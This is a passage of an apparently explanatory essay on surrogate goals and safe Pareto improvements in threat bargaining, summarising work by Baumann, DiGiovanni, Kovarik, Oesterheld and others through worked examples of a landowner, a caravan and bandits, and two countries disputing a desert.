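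Baumann doesn't consider this argument decisive. He thinks hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in, might still be valuable, and suggests adopting a surrogate goal first so that any punishment for later measures falls on the surrogate. That order would work best if threateners didn't expect the later measures. A neighbour who expected a flat refusal to negotiate to follow the button would have reason to object to the button itself.

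The shredder destroys value to keep the substitute neutral, since a button that cost nothing to press would be threatener-friendly. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found a related use for destroying value. They study two players who agree beforehand to replace the outcomes of a game with better ones while keeping its strategic structure intact. In one of their examples, this requires improving player 1's payoffs while leaving player 2's exactly as they were. One outcome, worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, has to be replaced with one worth 5 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. The players can reach an outcome worth 5 to each of them, so player 2 commits to destroying its own 5. Without such a commitment, no agreement of this kind is possible in that game.

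The substitute needs adjusting over time, because the burden of carrying out either threat changes. Baumann notes that platinum spheres could become easy to make if mining improved, or hard to make if other industries used up the platinum. A fixed sum in banknotes loses value through inflation, and an arsonist's risk of being caught depends on how many constables the county employs. The burden also differs between threateners. A rich neighbour would hardly notice a sum that would ruin a poor one, though both might fear prison equally.

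Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal, though harming one must not harm the other. The target could also adopt a *surrogate goal function*, a rule that assigns a surrogate to each set of circumstances so that threatening it remains as attractive as threatening the original goal. The landowner's rule might set the sum for the shredder according to the presser's wealth and the current sentence for arson. Baumann also considers having the agent care about whichever surrogate it would choose if it could work out all the details. Threateners would then have to be able to work out which surrogate that is, because nobody can threaten an unspecified goal. If they couldn't, they would go back to threatening the house.

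### Costs that only the threatener knows

The landowner can't set a neutral price if he doesn't know how much arson would hurt the neighbour herself. She may know things he doesn't, such as that her brother is the constable or that her customers would leave her after a fire. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, writes that without such private information a surrogate would need only an "infinitesimally small concession" to the threatener. When she does have private information, the landowner may offer what he thinks is a discount and she may still prefer arson. He could offer a larger discount, but that would weaken his bargaining position.

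Baumann's 2019 model of private information quantifies this trade-off. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θS her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Both are usually negative, and only she knows them. She believes the target has the surrogate goal, so she threatens it if θS is greater than θO, and otherwise threatens the original goal.

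The target's gain is the harm it avoids. If p is the chance that a threat ends up being carried out (the product qp in the earlier payoff calculation), the surrogate improves the target's average payoff by

p · T · P(θS > θO),

where the last factor is the chance that the threatener prefers the surrogate.

To find the loss, Baumann treats the size of the concession as something the two sides bargain over. If they fail to agree, the target gets −αT and the threatener gets −αC, where α measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1. If they agree on a concession R, the target gets −R and the threatener gets R. Agreeing therefore leaves the target better off by αT − R and the threatener better off by αC + R than failing to agree.

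He then applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule by which the parties choose the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. The product (αT − R)(αC + R) is largest where its derivative with respect to R is zero:

−(αC + R) + (αT − R) = 0, which gives R = α(T − C)/2.

The less the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, the more the target concedes. With T = 100, C = 2 and α = 0.2, the concession is 9.8. If the threatener would lose nothing, the concession would be 10.

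Since C is just the threatener's payoff with the sign reversed, moving from the original goal to the surrogate raises the concession by α(θS − θO)/2. This happens only when she prefers the surrogate. When she doesn't, she threatens the original goal and the concession stays the same. The target's average bargaining loss is therefore

α · E[(θS − θO)+]/2,

where E means the average and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

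In Baumann's example, θO and θS are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. He sets the mean of θO to 0 for convenience and calls the mean of θS μ, so a higher μ means a friendlier surrogate. The first three columns below come from his formulas. The last two show the target's net gain for a small harm and then a large one, if one threat in ten is carried out and α is 0.5.

| μ | Chance of deflection | Loss term E[(θS − θO)+] | Net gain if T = 5 | Net gain if T = 100 |
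|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.35 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | −0.05 | 8.70 |

As the surrogate becomes more attractive to threateners, each further gain in the chance of deflection adds more to the target's bargaining loss. Raising μ from −1 to 0 adds 26 percentage points to the chance of deflection and 0.36 to the loss term. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 16 points and increases the loss term by 0.85, because most of the threateners who receive the extra incentive would have used the surrogate anyway. Baumann concludes that a target can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still have a high chance of deflecting threats.

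When the harm is small, the target should accept a surrogate that fails half the time, and a very friendly one would leave it worse off than having none. When the harm is large, the bargaining loss hardly matters. At μ = 2, the surrogate makes the target better off overall once T is above about 5.6. If only one threat in a thousand were carried out, T would have to be above about 560. To judge whether a surrogate is worthwhile, the target therefore needs a rough idea of how often threats end in harm, as well as the size of T.

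The formula for the gain is probably too optimistic. Baumann multiplies p by the chance of deflection, as if everyone were equally likely to carry out a threat. But the people most willing to burn a house have a high θO, and they are also the least likely to find the button more attractive. If threateners follow through only when θO is zero or more, as in Baumann's simpler game, then at μ = 0 the surrogate deflects only one in four of the threats that would have ended in a fire, not one in two. The formula for the loss is weak for a different reason. It relies on the Nash solution, which describes parties who always reach an agreement, and if they did, nobody would ever carry out a threat. Baumann says that it is debatable which outcome to assume when bargaining fails, and that he is mainly interested in the qualitative pattern.

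The model also supports his advice to choose a surrogate that resembles the original goal. The target gets such poor terms in the table because the two payoffs vary independently. If they had a correlation of 0.875, a surrogate with μ = 0.5 would deflect 84% of threats with a loss term of 0.54. With independent payoffs, a surrogate with about the same loss term deflects only 50%. So if fear of her customers' opinion holds the neighbour back, a button that embarrasses her in front of them might help the landowner more than a bigger discount on the banknotes.

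### A cautious threatener

The threatener also has to guess how much the target cares about what she threatens. Most people want to keep their houses, so the neighbour knows roughly what a threat of arson can achieve. She has no similar experience with threats involving buttons, so even if she believes that the agent minds the button, she may be unsure how much.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, models this with a single measure of vulnerability to threats. It can include how much the target cares about a goal, how costly it would be to carry out the threat and how third parties would react. The threatener's estimates for the initial goal and the surrogate are the random variables Xi and Xs, and U(x) is her utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability x. She threatens the surrogate only if

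E[U(Xs)] > E[U(Xi)].

If the threatener knew both vulnerabilities, the surrogate would only have to be slightly more vulnerable than the original goal. If U were a straight line, she would compare average vulnerabilities, and a slightly higher average for the surrogate would be enough. If she likes risk and knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, a higher average is more than enough. But if she is cautious, uncertainty about the surrogate's vulnerability makes her less willing to threaten it.

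Baumann illustrates a threatener's caution with the utility function U(x) = 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability of the goal she targets. She gets 0 from a goal with vulnerability 1 and 0.9 from one with vulnerability 10, but −9 from one with vulnerability 0.1. She has little to gain from an unusually good target and a lot to lose from a bad one. For instance, the agent might dismiss her threat, and she would then shred her own money for nothing.

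He assumes that both estimates follow *lognormal* distributions, which means that their logarithms follow normal distributions with means μi and μs and variances σi² and σs². He considers this plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. The average of 1/X is then exp(−μ + σ²/2), so the threatener prefers the surrogate if

μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2.

Suppose she knows that the house's vulnerability is exactly 1, so μi and σi² are both zero, and that the variance for the button, σs², is 2. Then μs has to be greater than 1. The median of a lognormal distribution is exp(μ), so the button's median vulnerability must be above about 2.7. Its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2) and must be above about 7.4, so the landowner has to make himself, on average, more than seven times as vulnerable through the button as through the house before she will switch. Even at that point, she thinks there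 is nearly a one-in-four chance that he is less vulnerable through the button.

Reducing the threatener's uncertainty would help far more than offering a better surrogate. If the variance were 0.5 instead of 2, a median of about 1.3 and a mean of about 1.6 would be enough. But Baumann thinks the threatened party can mostly influence μs and has less control over the variance of other people's estimates.

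The result depends heavily on the shape of U. Baumann also considers U(x) = x^a with a > 0, for which the condition becomes μs + aσs²/2 > μi + aσi²/2. With a = 0.5 and the same variances, the surrogate's median could be as low as 0.61, although its mean would still have to be above 1.65. This threatener is only mildly cautious, so the chance of a very vulnerable target partly makes up for the risk of a poor one. Baumann says it isn't clear whether real threateners have utility functions that create severe trade-offs. He also leaves out how much the extra vulnerability would hurt the target, so the factor of seven doesn't translate directly into lost fields.

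### Several targets who share a goal

Suppose the landowner's sister also lives in his house and owns a field of her own. The neighbour can threaten one fire and demand both fields. If brother and sister each adopt a different button as a surrogate, the neighbour has to press both buttons to put the same pressure on them. That would leave her 4 worse off, at 2 per button, while setting the fire would still leave her only 2 worse off, so she may go back to threatening the house. Baumann makes this point about a family whose members all want one of them to stay alive. He adds that threatening people one at a time can also be more effective, so separate surrogates don't always make threats less attractive.

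A single shared button would solve the siblings' problem, but people whose interests overlap only partly might not want to share one. For example, a tenant who keeps a few tools in the house would lose little in a fire. If he adopted the siblings' button and minded its being pressed as much as they did, the neighbour would start making demands of him as well as of them.

Baumann's solution is to assign a surrogate to every original goal so that the distances between goals stay the same. People with the same original goal would get the same surrogate, people with similar goals similar surrogates, and people with unrelated goals unrelated ones. This assignment is an *isometric mapping*. If f assigns the surrogates and d measures how far apart two goals are, then d(f(A), f(B)) = d(A, B) for any goals A and B. People whom a single threat could target together through their original goals could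 still be targeted together through their surrogates. The mapping does not by itself ensure that threatening a surrogate takes the same resources as threatening the original, so the targets would still have to arrange that.

It would also be hard to get everyone to use the same mapping. Baumann notes that people can easily choose different surrogates by using long random numbers, but that choosing the same one without communicating requires a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough that everyone expects the others to pick it. Arbitrary harmless outcomes rarely stand out. People might also have reasons to depart from the mapping. An unusual surrogate might attract fewer threats, and a popular one might be shared by powerful people who could prohibit threats against it.

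A target may need other people to adopt the surrogate goal too, even if nobody shares his original goal. The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that threateners often judge a person's goals by what people in general want. A man in a fight assumes that a punch in the face will hurt his opponent because nobody likes being punched, without having studied that opponent. Similarly, a stranger who wanted the landowner's field would probably threaten to burn his house without asking whether he cared about a button. The stranger would think of the button first only if a large part of the population had adopted buttons and responded to threats against them. The same post suggests this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice.

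## Fixing how the target responds: the same as to a real threat

Even a well-chosen button is useless if the land agent ignores threats involving it because he knows the house is safe. Oesterheld and colleagues have the same worry about language models, which might be less likely to give in to a threat identified as harmless. The landowner therefore has to fix his agent's responses beforehand and decide exactly what they should match.

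### What the responses have to match

The landowner needs a property that DiGiovanni calls *concession equivalence*. A target has it if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. The definition also includes α, the ratio of what the threatener would lose by carrying out the original threat to what it would lose by carrying out the surrogate threat.

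Let S(D, k, c) be the chance that the target concedes to demand D when the threatener backs it with a surrogate threat of credibility k that she would lose c by carrying out. Let O(D, k, C) be the same chance for an original threat that she would lose C by carrying out. The target's policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if

S(D, k, c) = O(D, k, αc)

for every demand. At α = 1, she loses the same amount either way. DiGiovanni drops the α and simply calls a policy concession-equivalent when α is barely above 1. If the neighbour gets her small discount, losing 1.9 by pressing the button instead of 2 by burning the house, α is about 1.05.

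The agent's rate of giving in has to match for every demand, not just on average. Suppose he gives in to 80% of arson threats, whether the neighbour wants a field or a cartload of hay. When she threatens to press the button, he gives in to 90% of demands for hay but only 70% of demands for a field. If both demands are equally common, his overall rate is still 80%. But a neighbour who wants the field gets 6.7 per threat from the button and 7.8 from arson, so she threatens to burn the house.

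The definition also compares only equally credible threats. An agent who is sure the neighbour is bluffing about the button can ignore her and still be concession-equivalent, as long as he would also ignore an arson threat he was sure was a bluff. Concession equivalence is therefore a condition on the target alone.

An agent can meet this condition by following a rule, without caring about the button at all. The landowner could write in his agent's contract: "If someone threatens to press the button, imagine that she has threatened the house instead and is just as likely to go through with it, and respond as you would to that threat." One of the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues built for language models is similar in that the model considers only the real threat when deciding how to reply.

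DiGiovanni argues that a concession-equivalent target leaves both sides better off, whatever they demand, but only if everything else stays fixed. Once the landowner knows his house is safe, he might well change something else, for example by hiring a different agent.

Suppose he has two candidates. One refuses one threat in five and the other refuses three in five, and both treat button threats exactly like arson threats. If the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example and the neighbour still carries out half of the refused threats, the averages per threat are as follows.

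| Agent | Landowner, no button | Landowner, with button | Neighbour, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one threat in five | −18 | −8 | 7.8 |
| Refuses three threats in five | −34 | −4 | 3.4 |

The landowner would hire the milder agent if there were no button, but with the button he does better with the stubborn one. The neighbour's average then falls from 7.8 to 3.4, even though the agent keeps to his contract. She can't recover the difference by going back to arson, because this agent would refuse just as often. If she went back anyway, the landowner would lose 34 per threat and might regret his choice.

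### The caravan and the bandits

This is the main difficulty Vojta Kovarik raises in his 2021 report, *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals*. He works it out for a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live, and he doesn't claim the objection is new.

The caravan's goods are worth $10. Each side must spend $1 on food, but the bandits can forage instead if they leave the caravan alone. If they ambush it with weapons and it gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest, so each ends up with 3 after paying for food. If it resists, the goods are lost and people on both sides get hurt, an outcome worth −2 to each side.

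The bandits could also make their demand unarmed. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4. If it resists, it keeps its goods and the bandits have wasted a day's food. In the table, the caravan's payoff comes first.

| | Bandits demand armed | Bandits demand unarmed | Bandits leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |

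Normally nobody would hand over goods to unarmed bandits, so the bandits bring weapons. Kovarik assumes that the caravan then gives in, and both sides get 3.

Suppose the caravan commits to answering an unarmed demand just as it would answer an armed one. If it would have given in, each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it would have resisted, it gets 9 instead of −2, and the bandits get −1 instead of −2. Both sides gain in either case, so replacing armed demands with unarmed ones looks safe.

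If the merchant knows about the swap when he chooses his instructions, the bandits can end up worse off. They do better unarmed whatever he chooses, since they get 4 instead of 3 from a caravan that gives in and −1 instead of −2 from one that resists. The merchant can work this out, so he expects them to come unarmed. Against unarmed bandits, he gets 4 if the caravan gives in and 9 if it resists, so he tells it to resist. This is the only equilibrium if the bandits ambush the caravan at all. The merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1, which is 4 less than they got without the swap.

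The bandits may then give up. Kovarik supposes that they could earn 1 as farmers, which is better than −1, so they leave the forest and the merchant still gets 9. He considers this outcome desirable.

This result would be less desirable if the other side did something useful. Kovarik replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and collect their share from passing caravans. If the rangers leave, a merchant who sends a caravan gets −1, so he stays home and gets 0, while the rangers get 1 from other work. Each side used to get 3. The arrangement improved every outcome of the ambush but left both sides worse off, because it changed what they did beforehand.

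Kovarik uses a story about a fairy to describe the case in which the swap would work fully as intended. The merchant and the bandit chief have already sent out their people and can no longer change their orders. A fairy nobody has ever heard of then appears and offers both sides a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with better ones. Since neither side chose its orders with her in mind, the contract can only help. In reality, people know about the contract before they give their orders, so Kovarik concludes that they would have to act as if they didn't.

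### Many merchants and many journeys

Nobody has to exploit the swap on purpose. Kovarik also considers a large number of merchants and bandit groups who meet at random. Each behaves in a fixed way, and those who do well become more common. Unarmed bandits do better than armed ones and gradually replace them. After that, merchants who resist do better than those who give in.

If a share ε of the bandits still carry weapons, a merchant who always resists gets 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average, and one who always gives in gets 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. The two are equal at ε = 0.5, so resisting is better on average when more than half of the bandits are unarmed. When nine in ten are unarmed, resisting brings 7.9 and giving in brings 3.9. If the bandits have the option of farming, they eventually switch to it.

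Something similar could happen to the landowner. Even if he never decided to exploit the button, his stubborn agents would get better results than his mild ones, and he would tend to keep the agents who did well. Kovarik thinks a principal's preference for tougher delegates could even be subconscious.

Repeated dealings between the same two parties can prevent this. If both care about their average payoff over many journeys, one of the many possible equilibria is that the bandits come unarmed and the caravan gives in. The bandits threaten to bring weapons on every later journey if the caravan ever resists. A merchant who resists once gains 5 on that journey but gets 3 instead of 4 on each later one, so after more than five further journeys he is worse off. The bandits don't have to bring the weapons as long as he believes they would.

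This remedy depends on the bandits and the merchant meeting often enough. It also depends on a second threat that the substitute doesn't cover, which is that the bandits will punish the merchant by bringing real weapons.

The bandits could also let the merchant see their choice before he gives his orders. If he sees that they are unarmed, he tells the caravan to resist and the bandits get −1. If he sees weapons, he tells it to give in and the bandits get 3. They therefore bring weapons, and both sides get the same outcome as before. Kovarik finds the same result if the merchant can predict the bandits perfectly, or has a good enough chance of learning that they have switched to unarmed demands.

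### Two meanings of "treat alike"

In the discussion of Kovarik's report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the swap doesn't need an agreement between the two sides. The caravan can commit on its own to treating toy guns like real ones. It will resist toy guns exactly as often as it would have resisted real guns, and anyone hit by a foam dart will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits might as well bring toys, which may be cheaper and don't kill anyone. If they bring real guns anyway, the caravan is no worse off than before.

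Shah also thought that a caravan could become known for treating toy guns this way. Bandits would then use toys against that caravan and real guns against the others, and its owner would do better than his competitors.

Kovarik replied that the bandits would need to know more than this. A merchant always gains by promising to treat toys like real guns. Once most bandits bring toys, he also gains by ordering his guards to resist everybody. The bandits can see that he responds to toys and guns alike, but they may not be able to tell whether he would have given the same order if nobody had invented the swap.

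Kovarik and Shah understood the promise differently. Kovarik took it to mean *equal treatment*, where the caravan responds to armed and unarmed demands the same way. A caravan that resists everybody keeps this promise. Shah took it to mean *unchanged policy*, where the merchant first works out the right response in a world where all demands are armed, then uses that response for unarmed demands too. If he later told the caravan to resist everybody because the bandits were now unarmed, he would break this promise.

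In Kovarik's example, the caravan's payoff is 3 if it gives in to armed bandits and −2 if it resists. A merchant who promises to keep the same policy must therefore give in to unarmed bandits too, and both sides then get 4.

Shah argued that bandits should leave their weapons at home only for a merchant who promises an unchanged policy. A merchant who promises only equal treatment can still order resistance, which would leave the bandits worse off than if they had come armed and he had given in. Kovarik agreed, but still doubted whether anyone could make the stronger promise.

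Likewise, both of the landowner's candidates offer equal treatment, but only the milder one continues the policy the landowner would have chosen without a button. The neighbour therefore needs to know how the landowner chose his agent as well as what the agent's contract requires.

Even an honest merchant might not know what an unchanged policy would be, because the original game has equilibria other than the one in which the caravan gives in. If the caravan resists at least three armed demands in five, the bandits can expect to gain nothing from an ambush and leave it alone. The merchant could claim that he would always have resisted that often, and the bandits could claim that he would always have given in, since each side does better in the equilibrium it describes.

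### Who could promise an unchanged policy

Kovarik wrote that he had no clue how to make such a promise. Once unarmed demands are possible, a world with only armed ones may be so different that its whole history would have been different. It might not even be clear who "you" would be in it.

He also doubted people's ability to commit themselves. Legal contracts help, unless one party is powerful enough to make them hard to enforce. A leader's stubbornness does not commit his institution. A head of state might be willing to start the suicidal war he threatened, but his own side might overthrow him first.

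Oesterheld, who also took part in the discussion, admitted that he and Conitzer had spent little space on these questions in their paper, but he would have liked Kovarik to discuss in more detail when the assumption is realistic. He said it is easy to construct simple and somewhat plausible cases in which a safe Pareto improvement makes a substantial difference.

His example was lawyers who are paid according to the substitute payoffs. Suppose two companies in a dispute agree on a harmless replacement for a ruinous lawsuit. Each hires a lawyer to negotiate, and if the talks break down, the lawyer's fee falls by as much as it would have fallen after the lawsuit. The lawyer has the same reason to avoid a breakdown as in any other case. He can rely on habits he formed in negotiations where failure did real damage, so nobody has to imagine a different history of the world.

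Kovarik accepted that such exceptions might work, but noted that the client still chooses the lawyer. He suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, and that the profession may already select for aggression. He guessed that the arrangement is more likely to work in one-off disputes, because there is less selection for toughness before they begin. A company that negotiates every week would soon notice which lawyers now get the best results.

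The landowner could try something like this by committing to keep his current agent, who worked for him for ten years before anyone thought of a button and refused one arson threat in five. This fits Baumann's advice that a target should ideally respond to threats as it did before it changed its goals. Past behaviour is much easier to check than behaviour in an imaginary world, but it becomes a poorer guide as time passes, because the agent might have changed his ways even without the button, for instance if arson had become more common.

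Kovarik's related suggestion is that delegates could commit to keeping their policy unchanged for a certain period. He also mentions side payments to whichever side the swap makes worse off, but leaves the details open. In the caravan game, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1 when he orders resistance. If he paid them between 4 and 6, both sides would have at least the 3 that they started with. But they would have to agree on the amount, and the swap is meant to spare them that sort of haggling.

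He thought that very powerful AI systems would find it easier to promise an unchanged policy. Such systems might also discover surrogate goals, or something better, without human help, which would make it less useful for people to study them now. Oesterheld had some sympathy with this argument but saw gaps in it. Whether a surrogate goal works could depend on subtle features of an agent's design, which designers might overlook if they didn't understand the theory.

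### Two tests for unchanged demands

DiGiovanni's agenda turns this dispute into two more general tests, which apply to any safe Pareto improvement and concern what each party demands in bargaining. The landowner demands more when he insists more often on keeping his field, so an agent who refuses more often makes higher demands.

*Participation independence* means that a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. The two conditions differ in what the party expected when it chose its demands.

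Suppose two parties are dividing a pie, and one expects the other to join an arrangement that makes conflict harmless. It therefore decides to demand 60%, and it will stick to that whether or not the other side joins, so it satisfies participation independence. But if it had known that the other side would stay out, it would have worried about a real conflict and demanded only 50%, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

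If the first party demands 60% instead of 50%, while the other side demands 50% and stays out of the arrangement, the demands add up to 110%. The parties then end up in a conflict that is no less harmful than before. If the first party had demanded 50%, they could have divided the pie peacefully.

DiGiovanni's definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence use p for the bargaining programs the parties start with and f for the change the arrangement makes to them. A program is a plan of action that can depend on what the other parties do. Both tests require f to leave every party's demands as they were in p. Given that, party i satisfies participation independence if it would have chosen the same program pᵢ had the others used their original programs instead of the changed ones. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it would have chosen pᵢ had it *believed* that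 they would use their original programs. DiGiovanni says he may revise these definitions.

Participation independence means that the landowner's agent refuses just as often whether or not the neighbour uses the button, so the neighbour doesn't weaken her bargaining position by using it. This requirement is also part of one set of conditions under which each side would choose to join.

The caravan game shows how little this requirement can guarantee. A merchant who orders his caravan to resist everybody meets it, since the caravan resists whether or not the bandits bring weapons. Given that order, the bandits are better off unarmed, with −1 instead of −2. They are still worse off than before, when they got 3, because the merchant gave the order expecting them to come unarmed. He fails foreknowledge independence, because he would have told the caravan to give in if he had known that the bandits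 would always bring weapons.

Foreknowledge independence comes close to what Shah wanted from the merchant. DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for requiring it, but reports that some researchers consider it important. It protects a party whose counterpart never joins. If the landowner hires the stubborn agent and the neighbour ignores the button, he loses 34 per threat instead of 18. If he had chosen his agent as though she would ignore the button, it could not have caused this extra loss.

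Which test other parties would insist on is an open question. Participation independence is easier to satisfy and probably easier to check, because it concerns how a delegate would react to different behaviour by the other side. The neighbour could check foreknowledge independence only if she knew why the landowner made his earlier choices. She still has a strong case for insisting on it, because a landowner who passes only the easier test can leave her with less than half of what she used to get.

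### Adopting the surrogate before other commitments

The landowner's choice of a stubborn agent went wrong because he made it knowing that a refusal could no longer lose him the house. Someone who still had as much to lose as before would have chosen differently.

This is why the surrogate goal should come before other bargaining commitments. If the agent adopts it first, he will dread the button as much as a fire when he decides how often to refuse. Refusing will be as risky to him as before, so he has no new reason to become stubborn. If the landowner decides how often to refuse before giving the agent the surrogate goal, the landowner makes that decision with nothing at stake.

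DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld as saying that it is important to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide whether to make other commitments". If an agent dreads the button but has orders to refuse three threats in five, he will follow the orders, and his dread will not change how often he refuses. The landowner would therefore have to hand over more authority than he might like. He must let the agent choose his own policy and not overrule it because it seems too soft.

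The rule in the agent's contract tells him to copy his response to arson, but somebody still has to decide what that response is. An agent with a real surrogate goal minds the button for its own sake, so he has the right incentives to decide this himself. DiGiovanni suggests, as a question for research, that a real surrogate goal might also make the arrangement easier to check. If a principal gives an AI system such a goal and delegates everything to it, other parties might only need to verify the change of goal, and not how the system would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

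Full delegation doesn't cover decisions the principal made earlier because he expected to use a surrogate. In another remark that DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld imagines that in 20 years he will instruct an AI to manage his resources. It would be a problem if he made decisions differently in the meantime, for instance about how to train his AI systems, because he knew he would use surrogate goals anyway. The landowner could likewise pick a quarrel over a boundary this year because he plans to install a button next year, and even a conscientious agent would then have to deal with the quarrel.

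An old commitment does less harm if the person who made it did not have a surrogate in mind. If the landowner's grandfather bound the estate never to give in to threats, before anyone had thought of using buttons as a surrogate, then an agent who refuses button threats is continuing a policy that the family adopted at the risk of its house. The neighbour may have trouble telling this apart from a new policy presented as an old one, but an early date that she can verify would help to persuade her.

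### The same rule for the threatener

Both tests apply to every party, including the neighbour. She should demand what she would have demanded if arson had been her only threat, and threaten only people she would have threatened with arson. Kovarik observes that once conflict is less harmful, people may make threats they wouldn't otherwise have dared to make.

A neutral button leaves the threatener's calculation unchanged, but a substitute threat that is much easier to carry out tempts her to make new threats. Unarmed demands are an example. Suppose a merchant's caravan resists 70% of the time. Armed bandits would get an average of −0.5 by ambushing it, so they leave it alone and the merchant gets 9. Unarmed bandits would get 0.5, so if the caravan commits itself to treating unarmed demands like armed ones, it becomes worth ambushing. The merchant then gets 4 the 30% of the time the caravan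 gives in and 9 the rest of the time, for an average of 7.5. He loses 1.5 per journey, even though the caravan resists as often as before, because bandits now ambush it.

Foreknowledge independence would require the bandits to leave this caravan alone, as they would have if real weapons had been their only option. The merchant has no obvious way to make them do so. Shah's account of the caravan's advantage assumed that bandits would keep threatening everyone at roughly the same rate, and he advised against making it too easy to threaten a caravan that honours toy guns.

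## Showing that both sides gain without predicting how they will play

The landowner could work out what the button was worth only because the example specified that his agent refused one threat in five and that the neighbour carried out half of the refused threats. A real landowner might know neither figure, and his neighbour might dispute any estimate he made. He would have a stronger case if he could show that both of them gain whatever the figures are.

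### Why nobody may have a forecast

A threat game usually has more than one equilibrium. In the bank-account dispute, the target pays in one and the threatener stays away in the other. Whether a proposed deal is an improvement depends on which equilibrium the parties would have reached without it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe three obstacles to a deal between the two drivers in Chicken. It may be unclear how they would have played without one. If they do have forecasts, each may expect to drive straight on while the other swerves, so no compromise looks attractive to both. They also have reason to hide what they expect, because a driver who claims to be sure that the other will swerve is in effect announcing that he will drive straight on.

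In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore treat the outcome as subject to *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty that people cannot express as probabilities. They look for changes that leave every party at least as well off in every case their assumptions allow.

### The Demand Game

The main example is a fuller version of the dispute in which two countries send flags instead of armies. Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament (the principal) leaves the decision to a commission (the delegate), which it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. The parliaments' instructions are public, and the commissions have to follow them.

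A country can raise an army or send only its leader. Either way, it can demand the desert or not. Aliceland's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

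If both countries have armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other. If neither has an army, rival demands do no damage.

By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. Both parliaments could instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3, although it is actually worth 1 to each country. A parliament could enforce this by cutting the commissioners' fees after a clash of leaders as sharply as it would have cut them after a war. Both countries would then have something like a surrogate goal.

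### What "safe" means

Let Γ stand for the original game and Π(Γ) for the outcome when the delegates play it. Since nobody knows that outcome in advance, Π(Γ) is a random variable. Let Γˢ be an altered game in which the delegates may have fewer actions to choose from and may value the outcomes differently from their principals. The function u gives the principals' true payoffs. Then Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if

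u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every principal. It is a *strict* one if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better.

The words "with certainty" make this stricter than a comparison of averages. An arrangement that usually helped Aliceland a great deal but occasionally left it slightly worse off than the default would not be safe, even if it were better on average. The altered game has to do at least as well as the default whether the commissions would have gone to war or one of them would have backed down.

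The inequality has the same Π on both sides, so it compares the same delegates in two different games. If Aliceland's parliament appointed a tougher commission because war was no longer possible, the guarantee would not hold. The merchant in the caravan game did much the same when he ordered his guards to resist.

### Two assumptions about the delegates

To compare the two games, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how play in one relates to play in the other.

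The first concerns *strictly dominated* actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better for the player whatever the other side does. Delegates never choose such an action, and they would play the same way if it did not exist. Removing it may cause other actions to become dominated, and these can be removed in the same way.

The second assumption is that the delegates play two *isomorphic* games in matching ways if neither game contains strictly dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, apart from the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured. For each player, a payoff of v in one game must correspond to mv + b in the other, where m is positive and both m and b are the same for every outcome. For instance, doubling all of Aliceland's payoffs and then adding four to each would not change which outcomes it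 prefers or which gambles it would take.

Some games can be matched with each other in several ways. For example, relabeling rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves rock–paper–scissors unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that one of the possible matchings describes the delegates' play, as does *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which applies the framework to promises that others can check afterwards. The proofs still work because if one matching leaves everyone at least as well off, all of them do.

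Both assumptions can hold at once. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book with one page for every possible game structure and a recommended action on each page. Given a game, a delegate crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what remains, and translates the recommendation into an action in that game. Such delegates would play games with the same structure in the same way, whether the book's recommendations were good or bad.

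Real delegates may be less consistent. The first assumption is doubtful if they can make further commitments of their own or will meet again. Two commissions that faced each other every year might not raise armies for fear of reprisals the next year, even though raising an army is the better choice in any single year.

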